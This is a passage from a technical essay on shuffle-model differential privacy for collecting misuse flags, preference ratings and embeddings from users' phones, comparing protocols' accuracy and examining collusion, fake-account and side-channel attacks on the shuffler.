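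The gain is small in the fully worked example, where letting phones sometimes send a blank lowers the squared error from just over 1.015 to 1. The example uses ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.46, and no developer could offer users a δ that large. For any fixed ε, the relative advantage of extra symbols disappears as δ goes to zero. For δ = 10^-8 and ε of about 3 or more, randomised response is exactly optimal. So a developer that collects one message per phone has little reason to look for anything more complicated than a noisy yes or no.

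### Sending more than one message

A phone can also send its noise separately from its data. In an example from Cheu's thesis, each phone sends its true bit and a second bit that is 1 with a small probability. After the shuffle, nobody can tell the noise bits from the real ones, so the batch reveals only the total number of 1s. The protocol is simple, but its error still depends on δ.

Ghazi and colleagues found a way to get almost the same error as in the central model:

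1. The noise from all the phones together should follow a Laplace distribution, rounded to whole numbers. This distribution splits into n independent parts, so each phone can draw its own part without knowing the others. Most phones draw zero.
2. The noise has to be negative about as often as positive, and a phone can't send a negative number of messages. Messages therefore come in two kinds, +1 and −1, and the developer subtracts one count from the other.
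3. The developer can also look at the +1 messages alone, and the noise among them is too small to hide one person's flag.
4. Each phone therefore draws another random number and sends that many extra +1 messages and equally many extra −1 messages. The extra pairs blur each count separately but cancel in the difference.

The developer can bring the final error as close to the central model's as it likes by having phones send more messages. If it accepts the Laplace noise that goes with a 10% smaller ε, the error in the example is about 1.8 people. The extra messages come to about 0.004 per phone, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

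The proof covers only what the developer sees after the shuffle. A phone with nothing to flag usually sends no message, and the shuffler can see that. To follow the rule that everybody reports, each phone would have to add encrypted dummy reports to reach a fixed number, and the developer would discard the dummies.

A more serious drawback is that the phone nearly always sends only its true flag, so users have almost no protection if the shuffler gives the developer the senders' addresses. With ε0 = 8, by contrast, about a quarter of the "yes" reports in the example are false, which leaves at least some doubt about each one.

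| Method | Typical error, in people | Messages per phone | What is left if the shuffler fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local randomised response | 1,100 | 1 | ε = 0.87, as there is no shuffler |
| Shuffled randomised response, noise set by the formula | 18 | 1 | Local ε of 8 |
| Shuffled randomised response, noise set by Shvets's limit | About 8 | 1 | Local ε of about 9.7 |
| Ghazi and colleagues' +1 and −1 messages | About 1.8 | Far below 1 on average, before dummies | Practically nothing |
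| Central Laplace noise | 1.6 | 1 | The developer has the true flags anyway |

For misuse flags, reducing the error from 18 to 1.8 is rarely worth losing the local ε guarantee, because the classifier's mistakes will usually cause a larger error than either.

Extra messages help more with numerical ratings. If each of n users has a number between 0 and 1 and the developer wants the sum, the squared error of any single-message protocol grows at least like n^(1/3), according to a theorem by Balle and colleagues that Cheu cites. Ignoring constants, that means an error of at least about 10 for a million users.

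A phone that can send several messages can split its noisy rating into random-looking pieces that add up to that rating. After the shuffler mixes everyone's pieces, the developer learns only the total. Ghazi and colleagues report that such protocols come arbitrarily close to the central model's accuracy with a few messages per phone. The later *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) extends the +1 and −1 method to sums of ratings.

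### From one flag to a list of categories

Suppose that each phone uses randomised response to report one of sixteen types of misuse, or "none". The standard error for a rare type is then

√(n·(e^ε0 + B − 2)) / (e^ε0 − 1),

where B is the number of entries on the list. With two entries, this is the earlier formula for a yes/no flag. For a million users and ε0 = 8, the error is still about 18 for the list of seventeen. It is 21 for a thousand entries, 38 for ten thousand and about 340 for a million. The final ε of 0.87 applies to all of them.

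A moderately long list of misuse types therefore adds little error, but the error applies to each type separately. If 1,000 people commit fraud, an error of 18 is negligible. If 20 people have started using the system for a new kind of blackmail, the developer probably won't notice, though it easily would in the central model. Splitting the counts by country or model version makes this worse because it shrinks the true counts but not the error.

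Long lists also produce false alarms. With a thousand types of misuse, two or three that nobody reported will seem to have more than 60 cases, because each type is another chance for a large error.

Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Power of Multiple Anonymous Messages*, compared the largest error over a whole list in the different models. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their results for fixed ε are:

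| Model | Largest error over the list | Communication per phone |
|---|---|---|
| Local | √n | A few bits |
| Shuffle, one message | The smaller of n^(1/4) and √B | A few bits for √B, about B bits for n^(1/4) |
| Shuffle, several messages | Constant | A few bits |
| Central | Constant | Not applicable |

The n^(1/4) in the single-message row comes from RAPPOR, which sends one bit for every entry on the list. At ε0 = 8, its error is about 140 people per entry regardless of the list's length, so it beats randomised response only when the list has more than roughly 170,000 entries. At that length, each report takes about 20 kilobytes. The lower bound of Ghazi and colleagues means that no other single-message encoding can improve much on the better of RAPPOR and randomised response.

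Using more symbols doesn't automatically improve privacy. Shvets (2026), in *Growing Alphabets in Canonical Shuffle Experiments*, constructed kinds of noise that give the same privacy as a yes/no flag, however many symbols the phones can send. His comparison covers only the case where all other users have the same true value.

Sending several messages per phone helps most when the list of categories is long. The +1 and −1 method works for categories if the phone attaches the category's name to each message. A user who changes category alters two counts, so each count needs about twice the noise, and the error in the example rises to about 3.6 people. The number of extra messages grows with the length of the list. By the same rough calculation as before, each phone sends 0.07 extra messages for sixteen categories, 4.5 for a thousand and about 4,500 for a million, again multiplied by an unspecified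 constant. For lists that long, the 2019 protocols of Ghazi and colleagues need far less communication, because the amount grows only with powers of the logarithms of n and B.

A protocol by Balcer and Cheu, described in Cheu's survey, prevents false alarms for types that nobody reported. For each type on the list, every phone sends its true bit and a second bit that is nearly always 1. If nobody has reported the type, the total of these bits can't exceed n, so the developer sets the count to zero whenever the total is n or less. As a result, the largest error no longer depends on the length of the list.

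This rule can also set small true counts to zero, so a new type of misuse may go unnoticed until a few dozen people or more are involved. Each phone must send two messages per type, or 2,000 messages for a list of 1,000 types. The first message in each pair is the true bit without noise, so this protocol also gives users no protection if the shuffler fails.

### Very long lists and unknown kinds of misuse

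A developer might want to count items whose possible values don't fit in a short list, such as the exact wording of jailbreak prompts, which people copy from one another to get around a model's safeguards. The list then consists of every possible text up to some length.

In some methods for long lists, the shuffler adds the noise. In an earlier protocol that Murakami and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their true entries and send them to the shuffler, which discards some at random, adds dummy reports for every entry on the list and mixes them all. Communication and computing time grow in proportion to the length of the list. For a list of a billion entries, Murakami and colleagues estimate about 100 terabits of communication and three years of computing.

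The paper's own protocol first removes the uncommon entries. Each phone sends its encrypted entry with a hash, a short code that many entries share. The shuffler adds dummies to the codes and mixes them, and the developer learns which codes are common. The developer then replaces each entry whose code is uncommon with an encrypted blank and returns the batch to the shuffler, which adds dummies only for the remaining entries. Several layers of encryption keep either party from following a report through these steps. This reduces the data sent for a billion entries to 260 gigabits and the time to about one day.

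The filter suits jailbreak prompts that have already spread widely, but it is less useful for early warning because it removes prompts that are still rare. Because the phones add no noise, users' privacy depends entirely on the shuffler and the developer not working together.

All these methods count identical entries, so when thousands of people paste the same jailbreak prompt, it gets one large count. But if thousands of people describe the same new scam in their own words, each description gets a count of one, which the noise hides. The phone could first classify each conversation by type, but only into types that somebody has already defined.

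An entry for "other misuse" helps a little, because the developer can infer from a sudden rise in its count that the list is missing a type of misuse. To identify that type, the developer needs text from another source, such as conversations that users agree to share. It can then add the type to the list and count it from the next period on.

### Tasks that stay harder without a trusted party

Shuffling works best for counting. For some other questions, Cheu proved in his thesis that any robust shuffle protocol needs far more users than the central model does. He turns the protocol into a program that reads users' data one at a time and keeps only the shuffled messages in its memory. The program starts by filling this memory with enough made-up reports. If the protocol is private with half of its users missing, the memory is then private at every moment, so known limits on programs with private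 memory also apply to the shuffle protocol.

One such task is feature selection. Each user has many yes/no attributes, and the developer wants to find one that is about as common as the most common one. For example, each phone might record which of 10,000 phrases occurred in flagged conversations. This is harder than counting categories because one user can have thousands of attributes and so affect thousands of counts. For d attributes, the number of users required grows with log d in the central model and with √d in the robust shuffle model. For 10,000 phrases, log d is about 9 and √d is 100, though the number of users also depends on constants and ε. If each phone sends only one message, Ghazi and colleagues show that the number of users must grow with d itself, which is hardly better than the local model.

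Counting how many different items occur is also harder in the shuffle model than in the central model. If the developer wants to know how many of d = 10,000 known jailbreak prompts are in use, Cheu's lower bound for the error is of order √d/ε, or about 115 prompts at ε = 0.87, ignoring constant factors. In the central model, the error is about 1/ε.

The largest gap is in parity learning. Each user has d bits and a label that indicates whether the number of 1s among a few particular bits is odd or even. The developer has to find those bits. No single bit reveals anything about the label, so the developer has to consider combinations, and 100 bits have about 79 million combinations of up to five. The number of users required grows with the logarithm of this count (about 18) in the central model and with its square root (about 8,900) in the robust shuffle model.

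The result suggests that shuffled reports are a poor way to discover that an unusual combination of circumstances leads to harm when none of them does so alone, although real misuse is unlikely to follow an odd-or-even rule. A developer that already suspects a particular combination can add it to the list of categories and count reports of it as usual.

These gaps apply to protocols with one round of reports and a guarantee that still holds when many users drop out. Shuffling can do much more without these restrictions. Cheu describes a two-round protocol by Beimel and colleagues that can imitate any central algorithm if most users are honest. The users exchange secret keys through the shuffler and then carry out the calculation jointly. Every pair of users needs its own key, so a million users would need about 500 billion keys. Su and colleagues point to newer work that can securely compute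 any function in one round if phones may send several messages.

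## Experiments with ratings, preferences and text

Besides counting misuse reports, developers train models on users' preferences between two answers. The experiments on private preference training described here use the central or the local model. None of them uses a shuffler, but they show what noise does to this kind of data. Researchers have used shufflers for choosing between options by live ratings, for classifying texts and for averaging vectors. (*Ask in the Crowd* (2026) does combine a shuffler with a language model, but its purpose is to hide users' prompts while the model answers them.)

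### A randomly flipped preference

Most preference training relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r, and a user prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A score difference of 0.41 therefore corresponds to a 60% preference. The phone can protect the choice by randomised response, as in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023). It reports the opposite choice with probability q = 1/(e^ε0 + 1). If the true share of users who prefer A is p, the share that the developer sees is

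p′ = q + p(1 − 2q).

At ε0 = 1, the flip probability q is about 27%, so a true preference of 60% appears as 54.6%. A developer who doesn't correct for this noise infers a score difference of 0.19, less than half the real one. Strong preferences are distorted more. Even if every user prefers A, only 73% of the reports favor A.

The developer corrects for the flips as with misuse flags, by subtracting q and dividing by 1 − 2q. The division multiplies the random error by 1/(1 − 2q), which is 2.16 at ε0 = 1. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the developer needs about 4.7 (2.16²) times as many for the same accuracy. At ε0 = 4, the 60% looks like 59.6%, and the developer needs only 8% more comparisons. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proves an error bound with the same factor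 for learning a whole scoring model, under simplifying assumptions.

A shuffler would let the phones add much less noise for the same ε. With a million users in the batch, ε0 = 4 gives an ε of 0.17 after shuffling. To reach 0.17 in the local model, the phones would have to flip 46% of the choices, and the developer would need about 140 times as many comparisons as without noise.

### Training on noisy preferences

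Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model by reducing a "loss", a number that falls as the user's preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other one. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects this loss for choices that are randomly flipped with probability q. The corrected loss is (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) times the loss for the reported choice, minus q/(1 − 2q) times the loss for the opposite choice. Averaged over the flips, it equals the loss for the user's original choice.

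In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assume a trusted trainer who knows the true choices. Their method, PrivDPO, randomly rescales each example's effect on the model. Its two possible training steps are exactly those that the corrected loss produces for an unflipped and a flipped choice, so the method is mathematically equivalent to flipping the choices and correcting the loss, although they present it as an alternative to flipping. Phones could therefore add the noise themselves, and the experiments are good evidence of how corrected flips affect a language model.

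The main experiments use Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 dialogues, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs for which training favoured the answer that people preferred, so random guessing would give 50%. The margin is how strongly training favoured that answer.

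| Training method | ε | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | No privacy | 64.8% | 0.393 |
| PrivDPO (equivalent to corrected flips) | 1 | 63.6% | 0.316 |
| Uncorrected flips | 1 | 60.3% | 0.109 |
| PrivDPO (equivalent to corrected flips) | 0.5 | 59.4% | 0.154 |
| Uncorrected flips | 0.5 | 58.6% | 0.040 |
| Noisy gradients, which also protect the text | 16 | 55% | 0.01 |

At ε = 1, the correction recovers most of the performance lost to noise. Uncorrected flips reduce the margin much more than the accuracy, as expected from the formula for p′, because they pull every preference towards 50% without reversing it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the PrivDPO model at ε = 0.5 won 48.7% of its comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. For another small model, Pythia-2.8B, the figure was only 40.2%. Most of the results come from a single training run each.

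Jiang and colleagues also tried to infer people's choices from the trained models. After subtracting what the original model and general learning explain, ordinary DPO raised the attack's success on training pairs by 9.8 percentage points, while PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 raised it by 0.01 points. They did not test any ε above 2, but at ε0 = 4, which a developer with a working shuffler could allow, fewer than 2% of the choices flip, so the loss of quality should be very small.

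Rankings contain more information than a choice between two answers, but they also reveal more about the user. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*, study rankings of eight answers in the local model. The device reports only four answers as the better half. It picks them at random, with probabilities that favour high-ranked answers, so most mistakes concern answers near the middle and the best and worst rarely change places. Plain randomised response instead flips every label with the same probability, about 38% at ε = 1.

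On Mistral-7B at ε = 1, the new method's average win rate against the model before preference training was 85.3%, compared with 84.7% for plain flips and 87.1% for the same training without noise. The noise lowered the win rate more on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, from 60.8% without noise to 52.9% with the new method and 51.1% with plain flips. Neither private method corrected the training loss for the flips, and adding that correction to plain flips might close the gap between the two. A scoring model, not people, produced the rankings.

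The ε in these experiments covers the position of one answer in one list. If a user ranks ten lists at ε = 1, the total ε is 10, and the ε for the complete rankings can be up to seven times that. Chen and colleagues leave stronger guarantees of this kind to future work.

### Users who give many ratings

A user who compares two answers every day faces the same problem. If her phone splits a total of ε = 3 over ten choices, each choice gets 0.3, and the phone flips each choice 43% of the time. Her ten reports together carry only about a quarter as much information as a single report at ε0 = 3. Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally, with an error bound for randomised response that grows as each user contributes more data.

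The alternative again relies on a trusted trainer. For each user, the trainer averages the model changes computed from that user's choices. It then leaves out users whose averages are far from the rest and adds noise, using less when the remaining averages are closer together. Averaging over many choices per user brings these averages closer together, so less noise is enough.

In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 choices per user, this method did better than the other user-level private methods. At ε = 8, GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over those of the model before preference training in 63% of cases. At ε = 3 it did so in only 39%, so the noisy training had made the model worse. As with misuse flags, a developer who uses a shuffler would do better to collect one comparison from each user per period.

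### The prompt and the answers stay exposed

Adding noise to a user's choice protects only that choice. If a user compares two answers about her cancer treatment, a random flip hides which one she preferred, but her diagnosis is still in the report. Jiang and colleagues assume that the prompt and both answers are public, and they warn that their method isn't sufficient otherwise. Real preference data often breaks this assumption. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that such data frequently includes users' own prompts, which can disclose their health or identity.

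*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes noisy gradient training as the usual way to protect the text as well. The trainer limits how far any one example can change the model and adds noise to every training step. In the last row of the table above, a model trained this way learned almost nothing even at ε = 16. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, with up to 15% better alignment than earlier private methods at ε between 2 and 5. But whoever does the training still has to hold the raw conversations, which a shuffler was supposed to avoid.

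Noisy choices therefore suit fixed test prompts better than private conversations. The developer writes the prompts, generates two answers to each and asks users which is better. Surveys also have public questions and private answers. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) trains models on answers to the World Values Survey.

Fixed prompts create a new problem for a shuffler, because each report must state which pair of answers it is about. Suppose a million users each rate one of 10,000 pairs. If the developer knows who received which pair, each user is hidden only among the roughly 100 people who rated the same pair. At ε0 = 4, fewer than four of them are likely to have answered at random, which is too few for the amplification formula to give any guarantee.

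The phone can solve this by drawing a pair at random from a list stored on the device and keeping the choice secret. Any of the million reports could then be hers, and the 2020 bound of Feldman and colleagues gives an ε of 0.23. If the developer only wants to know whether people prefer the new model to the old one, the report can omit the pair.

### Choosing between model versions by live ratings

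A developer could compare several versions of a model by giving each to an equal share of users and counting the thumbs-up, but many users would get a worse version until the test ended. Multi-armed bandit algorithms instead move users to the better versions as the ratings come in. In this setting, an algorithm's regret is the expected number of thumbs-up lost compared with giving everybody the best version from the start.

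Tenenbaum, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits in the Shuffle Model*, combined such an algorithm with shuffled counting. Their own example is clicks on advertisements, but thumbs-up ratings work in the same way:

1. The developer gives each remaining version to a new batch of users.
2. The phones send their noisy ratings through the shuffler, and the developer estimates the number of thumbs-up in each batch.
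3. For each version, the developer calculates a range that probably contains its true approval rate. The range allows for both chance and the privacy noise.
4. The developer drops any version whose range lies entirely below that of another.
5. The next round uses larger batches. Batch sizes grow exponentially, so there are few rounds and the privacy noise enters the totals only a few times.

The table compares regret across the models. T is the number of users, k is the number of versions, and Δ is the difference in approval between the best version and a worse one. With more than two versions, the terms containing Δ are summed over all the worse versions. The example has a million users, two versions with approval rates of 72% and 70%, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-8. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers are only rough.

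| Model | Growth of regret | Thumbs-up lost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | log T / Δ | 690 |
| Central | log T / Δ + k/ε | 710 |
| Shuffle | log T / Δ + k · √log(1/δ) · log T / ε | 1,900 |
| Local | log T / (ε²Δ) | 69,000 |

Giving everybody the worse version would lose only 20,000 thumbs-up, so the local model's figure means the developer learns nothing useful. Privacy multiplies the whole regret by 1/ε² in the local model, which increases regret most when the versions are nearly equally good, whereas in the shuffle model it adds a separate term that doesn't depend on Δ. The shuffle model's advantage depends on how strong a privacy guarantee the developer wants. At ε = 0.87, the same formulas give about 830 for the shuffle model and 910 for the local model, which is no clear difference.

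The result of Tenenbaum and colleagues also assumes that each user takes part only once, whereas people return to a chatbot every day. *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) covers returning users in a harder problem, where the best option depends on the user or the task. For example, one version may be better at programming and another at translation. If every user is new, regret in this problem grows like √T in the central model and T^(3/4) in the local model, or about 1,000 and 32,000 for a million users, again ignoring constants. With returning users, the shuffle algorithm's regret grows like T^(2/3), or about 10,000, which matches what the central model could achieve in that case.

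### Recognising topics without reading the text

Embeddings can help group differently worded descriptions of the same scam, which counting identical entries can't do. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The list gives the text's position in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

In *Learning from End User Data with Shuffled Differential Privacy over Kernel Densities*, Wagner (2025) uses embeddings to train a classifier on users' texts without collecting the texts. Each user has one text with a label, such as "sports" or "business". For each label, the developer learns a density, a function that is high wherever many texts with that label lie nearby. The density at a new text's embedding y is the average of e^(−‖x − y‖²) over users with that label, where x is the embedding of a user's text. The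 developer gives the new text the label with the highest density at y.

The difficulty is that the developer mustn't see any x. Wagner turns the problem into counting yes/no answers:

1. The developer publishes several hundred random wave-like functions. For texts, there are 768, the same as the number of dimensions.
2. The phone calculates the value of each function at its own x. It converts each value into a random bit, which is more likely to be 1 if the value is high.
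3. For each function, the phones send their bits through a shuffled counting protocol like those described earlier.
4. The developer now has 768 noisy totals for each label. A weighted sum of them approximates the density at any point, and the weights depend only on that point.

After this, the developer can classify any number of new texts without further privacy loss. But each user has answered 768 questions, and every answer counts towards her total ε. If that total is 3.2 and δ = 10^-6, Wagner's formula gives an ε of only about 0.02 for each one-bit answer.

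Wagner tested the method on 560,000 summaries of Wikipedia articles in 14 classes, 120,000 news articles in four classes and 67,300 sentences from film reviews in two classes, as well as on images. Under central differential privacy, accuracy was close to that without privacy, even at small ε. Under shuffling, accuracy depended on the details. A simpler variant, which compares a new text only with the average embedding of each class, was more accurate without noise, but the density described above tolerated noise better and was often more accurate with privacy.

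Of the three counting protocols, the one by Ghazi and colleagues, which uses +1 and −1 messages, was the most accurate, but phones had to send up to a few times as many messages as with randomised response. Randomised response needs exactly 768 messages of 11 bits per user, or about one kilobyte in total. The third protocol, which achieves δ = 0, needed orders of magnitude more.

The developer can also use the densities to get an idea of what a class is about. Wagner ranked 400,000 dictionary words by their density in each class. For sports news at ε of about 3.2, the top words with the most accurate protocol were "injury", "semifinalists" and "finalists". For films, randomised response gave "biopic", "movie" and "screenplay" with the density method, but "kaptai", "kakhi" and "kaloi" with the simpler method. Wagner didn't score these lists, so the evidence consists of examples. Still, a developer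 who sees the count for "other misuse" rise could use such a list to guess what the new type of misuse is.

The method would be harder to apply to misuse data than to news articles, because setting the noise on each phone requires knowing in advance how many users each class has. Wagner therefore adds a first round in which each user publishes her label with local noise and no shuffler. The main results use an ε of 5 for this round, which is added to the 3.2 if users distrust the developer itself. At ε = 5, a published label of "fraud" raises a 1% suspicion of fraud to about 60%.

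Results for rare classes are also less accurate, since the smallest error that Wagner's theorem guarantees is inversely proportional to the size of the class. A class in the news dataset has 30,000 texts, so the guaranteed error for a type of misuse with 1,000 users would be thirty times as large.

### Averaging vectors with one message per user

In Wagner's simpler variant, the developer needs only the average embedding of each class. In *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation*, Takagi and Liew (2026) looked for the best way to compute such an average when each phone sends a single message through a shuffler. In their method, each phone sends pure Gaussian noise with probability γ and otherwise sends its vector plus noise of the same size. The developer averages all the messages and divides by 1 − γ.

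Suppose that a million users each have an embedding with 768 coordinates and length 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.036. Let γ be 0.5, and let the noise added to each coordinate have a standard deviation of 1. Each message is then almost entirely noise, but the error in the average is only about 0.002 per coordinate. The shuffle index, a privacy measure that Takagi and Liew introduced in their earlier paper, gives an ε well below 0.01 for δ around one in a million. This ε is an approximation for large batches, so a developer would have to confirm it with an exact calculation.

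Users would still have some protection if the shuffler failed. Someone who intercepted one message and tried to tell which of two unrelated texts it came from would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Takagi and Liew prove that, as ε becomes very small, their method's error approaches that of Gaussian noise in the central model. PrivUnit, which is optimal in the local model, doesn't achieve this. In high dimensions, its squared error after shuffling is at least π/2 times the optimum, or about 57% higher. A developer who adds a shuffler to the best local method therefore gets less accurate results than the shuffle model allows.

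For a million users, "very small" means an ε of a few thousandths. At more common values such as ε = 1, central noise can be much more accurate than this theory guarantees for one shuffled message. Takagi and Liew expect that combining many very private rounds would give an efficient method at moderate ε, but they haven't proved it.

Their numerical tests calculate errors and privacy levels without using any text. In one test with 1,000 users, the error per coordinate is 3.16, although no coordinate of the true average can be larger than 1. The method is about as accurate in this test as adding noise centrally, but an average with that much error would be useless for sorting conversations.

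Even an accurate average describes only the centre of a class. If 1% of the users in a class start using a new trick, their texts move the average by at most 0.02. In the example with a million users, the privacy noise moves it by more than that, about 0.055.

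## Attacks on the shuffler and on the count

The ε of 0.87 for a million yes/no flags depends on the shuffler keeping its records secret, most phones adding noise honestly, and nobody learning anything by watching the phones send their reports. To use the count, the developer must also assume that people aren't lying. Researchers have found ways to attack all of these assumptions, and several of the defences protect one assumption by relying more on another.

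### A shuffler that shares its records

If the shuffler reveals to the developer which report came from which phone, only the local ε protects users. At ε0 = 8, a phone sends the wrong flag about once in 3,000 reports. In the example with 1,000 true flags among a million users, the developer would get a list of about 1,335 people who sent "yes", three quarters of whom had triggered the flag. A second week of reports would remove most of the remaining doubt about anyone who sent "yes" both times, because a phone with no true flag in either week does that only about once in nine million.

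This can happen without anyone planning it. If both parties keep their records, a hacker or a court order could bring the two sets of records together years later.

A developer can insure its users against such a leak by choosing a smaller ε0, which costs accuracy. For the same example:

| Local ε0 | Typical error in the count of 1,000 | Chance that a leaked "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 75% |
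| 6 | 50 | 29% |
| 4 | 138 | 5% |
| 2 | 425 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 960 | 0.3% |

At this misuse rate, the developer can lower ε0 to about 4 and still notice if misuse doubled. At ε0 = 2, the error is more than 40% of the true count. Most of the accuracy that shuffling offers therefore depends on the shuffler not revealing who sent each report.

### Who could run the shuffler

A company that already relays internet traffic has the equipment to run the shuffler, but it would have a reason to please the developer, its paying customer. A nonprofit would have less reason to do so, but probably also less money for a service that every phone must reach every week. *Doppio* (Dong, Cao and colleagues, 2025) suggests sharing the work among organisations that don't trust one another, such as technology companies, research institutes, nonprofits and regulators. Murakami and colleagues mention legally binding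 contracts as another way to hold a shuffler to its promises.

The simplest way to share the work is the mixnet mentioned earlier, a chain of servers run by different operators, which needs little bandwidth for short reports. For a million reports of 256 bytes each, the size that a common form of RSA encryption produces, each server passes on about 256 megabytes.

*Improving Utility and Security of the Shuffler-based Differential Privacy* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative in which each phone splits its report into random-looking pieces, one for each server. A majority of the servers shuffles the pieces in an order that the others don't know, and this repeats until every possible majority has had a turn. Five servers need ten rounds, and the final order stays secret if at most two of them collude, whereas a chain of five would tolerate four colluders. A shuffler can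 also bias the count by adding its own reports, and the protocol uses cryptography to prevent this.

Doppio needs three servers, one of which does its work in advance:

1. The assisting server agrees on a secret random number, the "mask", with each phone. It also prepares a shuffling order and the privacy noise, and splits both into random-looking halves for the two computing servers.
2. The phone subtracts the mask from its true flag and sends the result to both computing servers.
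3. Each computing server combines what it received with its half of the prepared material. The two also apply an extra shuffle that the assisting server doesn't know.
4. The developer adds the two outputs together and gets the shuffled reports, with the noise already in them.

The method is fast because the computing servers don't exchange any data during steps 2 to 4. Dong and colleagues processed 10,000 reports of 64 bits in 0.42 seconds and 100,000 in 13 seconds. With reports of 1,024 bits, 100,000 users took 168 seconds. Computation grows with the square of the number of users, and Dong and colleagues didn't test the system with a million users. The system also needs a fixed list of registered users and assumes that the servers follow the protocol.

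Doppio's weak point is that the phones add no noise. The assisting server holds every mask, so if it colluded with either computing server, the two could recover each user's true flag exactly. With a single shuffler and local noise at ε0 = 8, a user would keep a little deniability even if the shuffler colluded with the analysis server.

### Accounts that belong to the developer

The developer can also attack the crowd by paying users for copies of their reports, breaking into their accounts or creating fake accounts. None of these accounts count towards n in the amplification formula.

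In an example from Murakami and colleagues, ε rises from 1.1 to 8.3 when 10% of a million users collude with the developer. This jump comes from a cut-off in the amplification formula and doesn't show a leak of that size. Their ε0 is 8.3, just below the formula's limit for a million users at their δ of 10^-12 but just above its limit for the 900,000 who don't collude. Above the limit, the formula gives no amplification and returns ε0. With ε0 = 8.2, within both limits, the same collusion raises ε only from about 1.05 to 1.08. In their 2026 paper, Murakami and colleagues quote an increase from 1 to 7.2 that appears to have the same cause.

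In the flag example, with ε0 = 8 and δ = 10^-8, losing 10% of the crowd raises ε from 0.87 to 0.90. Murakami and colleagues cite estimates that 11% to 20% of accounts on the social network X are fake, and as much as 43% during elections. If 43% of the accounts in the batch added no protection, ε would be about 1.04. The formula gives no guarantee if fewer than about 456,000 honest users remain.

Smaller batches can tolerate fewer dishonest users. With 10,000 users and ε0 = 4, the formula applies only if about 8,500 of them are honest, so the developer could void the guarantee by controlling about 1,500 of the accounts.

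As with offline phones, the simplest defence is to set the noise for the smallest plausible number of honest users. To keep ε at 0.87 with half of the million users colluding, the phones must send the wrong flag twice as often, which raises the typical error from 18 people to 26. Murakami and colleagues say that allowing for 50% collusion can multiply the squared error by up to four, though in this example it only doubles. But users can't check the developer's guess about how many accounts are honest.

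### What a phone's traffic gives away

Encryption hides what a report contains, but observers such as the mobile operator or someone near the user's wireless network can still see that a phone sent something, when it did so and how large the message was. The shuffler sees all of this precisely. *Side-Channel Attacks and New Principles in the Shuffle Model of Differential Privacy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this information weakens the privacy guarantees. In its examples, timing and message length raised the privacy loss by 200% to 4,100%. The number of messages could destroy the guarantee altogether.

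The last problem affects protocols in which phones send a varying number of messages, such as Ghazi and colleagues' method with +1 and −1 messages. With 10,000 users and ε = 1, Wang and colleagues found that the number of messages from a phone equals its true flag more than 95% of the time.

Having each phone whose flag is 0 send one extra dummy is not a safe repair, because the developer can count the dummies when it decrypts the batch and learn exactly how many users have flag 0. Wang and colleagues instead have every phone add 1 to its value, so "no" becomes 1 and "yes" becomes 2. They then use the version of the protocol for sums of larger numbers, and the developer subtracts n at the end. Since no phone has the value 0 any more, a true "no" and a true "yes" produce equally many messages on average. The earlier remedy of topping up every phone's messages to a fixed total also works, because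 the developer then learns nothing new from the number of dummies.

An attacker who sees when phones transmit can weaken a privacy guarantee that relies on keeping secret who took part in which round. For example, if a developer questions 10,000 users one at a time, in an order that only the shuffler knows, the answers as a whole satisfy ε = 0.2 at ε0 = 2.81. But someone who sees when a particular user's phone transmits knows which answer is hers, and that answer has a 94.3% probability of being correct. The same problem arises in federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. If each round uses 1,000 phones chosen at random from 60,000, a user's ε for one round is 0.0064 when nobody knows which phones took part, but 0.27 when the attacker saw her phone take part.

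Having every phone send a misuse flag each week avoids this problem, because everyone is known to take part. If the developer has several questions, Wang and colleagues recommend asking them all at once and having each phone secretly pick one at random to answer. The same method hides which pair of answers a user has rated. Asking everything at once doesn't work when later questions depend on earlier answers. Each phone must then send a message in every round, all but one of them dummies, so sixty rounds require sixty messages per phone instead of one. As a compromise, a phone can send messages in only some of the rounds and hide among the users who chose the same ones.

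Message length can also reduce the number of reports that a user's report could be confused with. If the phone sends the name of a misuse category as text, "harassment" is longer than "fraud", and encryption doesn't reliably conceal the difference. Padding every report to the length of the longest possible one solves this. Padding adds almost no data for a list of sixteen categories, but it could multiply the amount of data for passages of text.

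Phones would also stand out if they added different amounts of noise, for example because a developer offered a stricter privacy setting to users who asked for it. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the settings can then sort the reports into groups, so each user is hidden only among the others in her group. Doppio avoids this by shuffling the reports before adding noise.

### Finding one user's report in the batch

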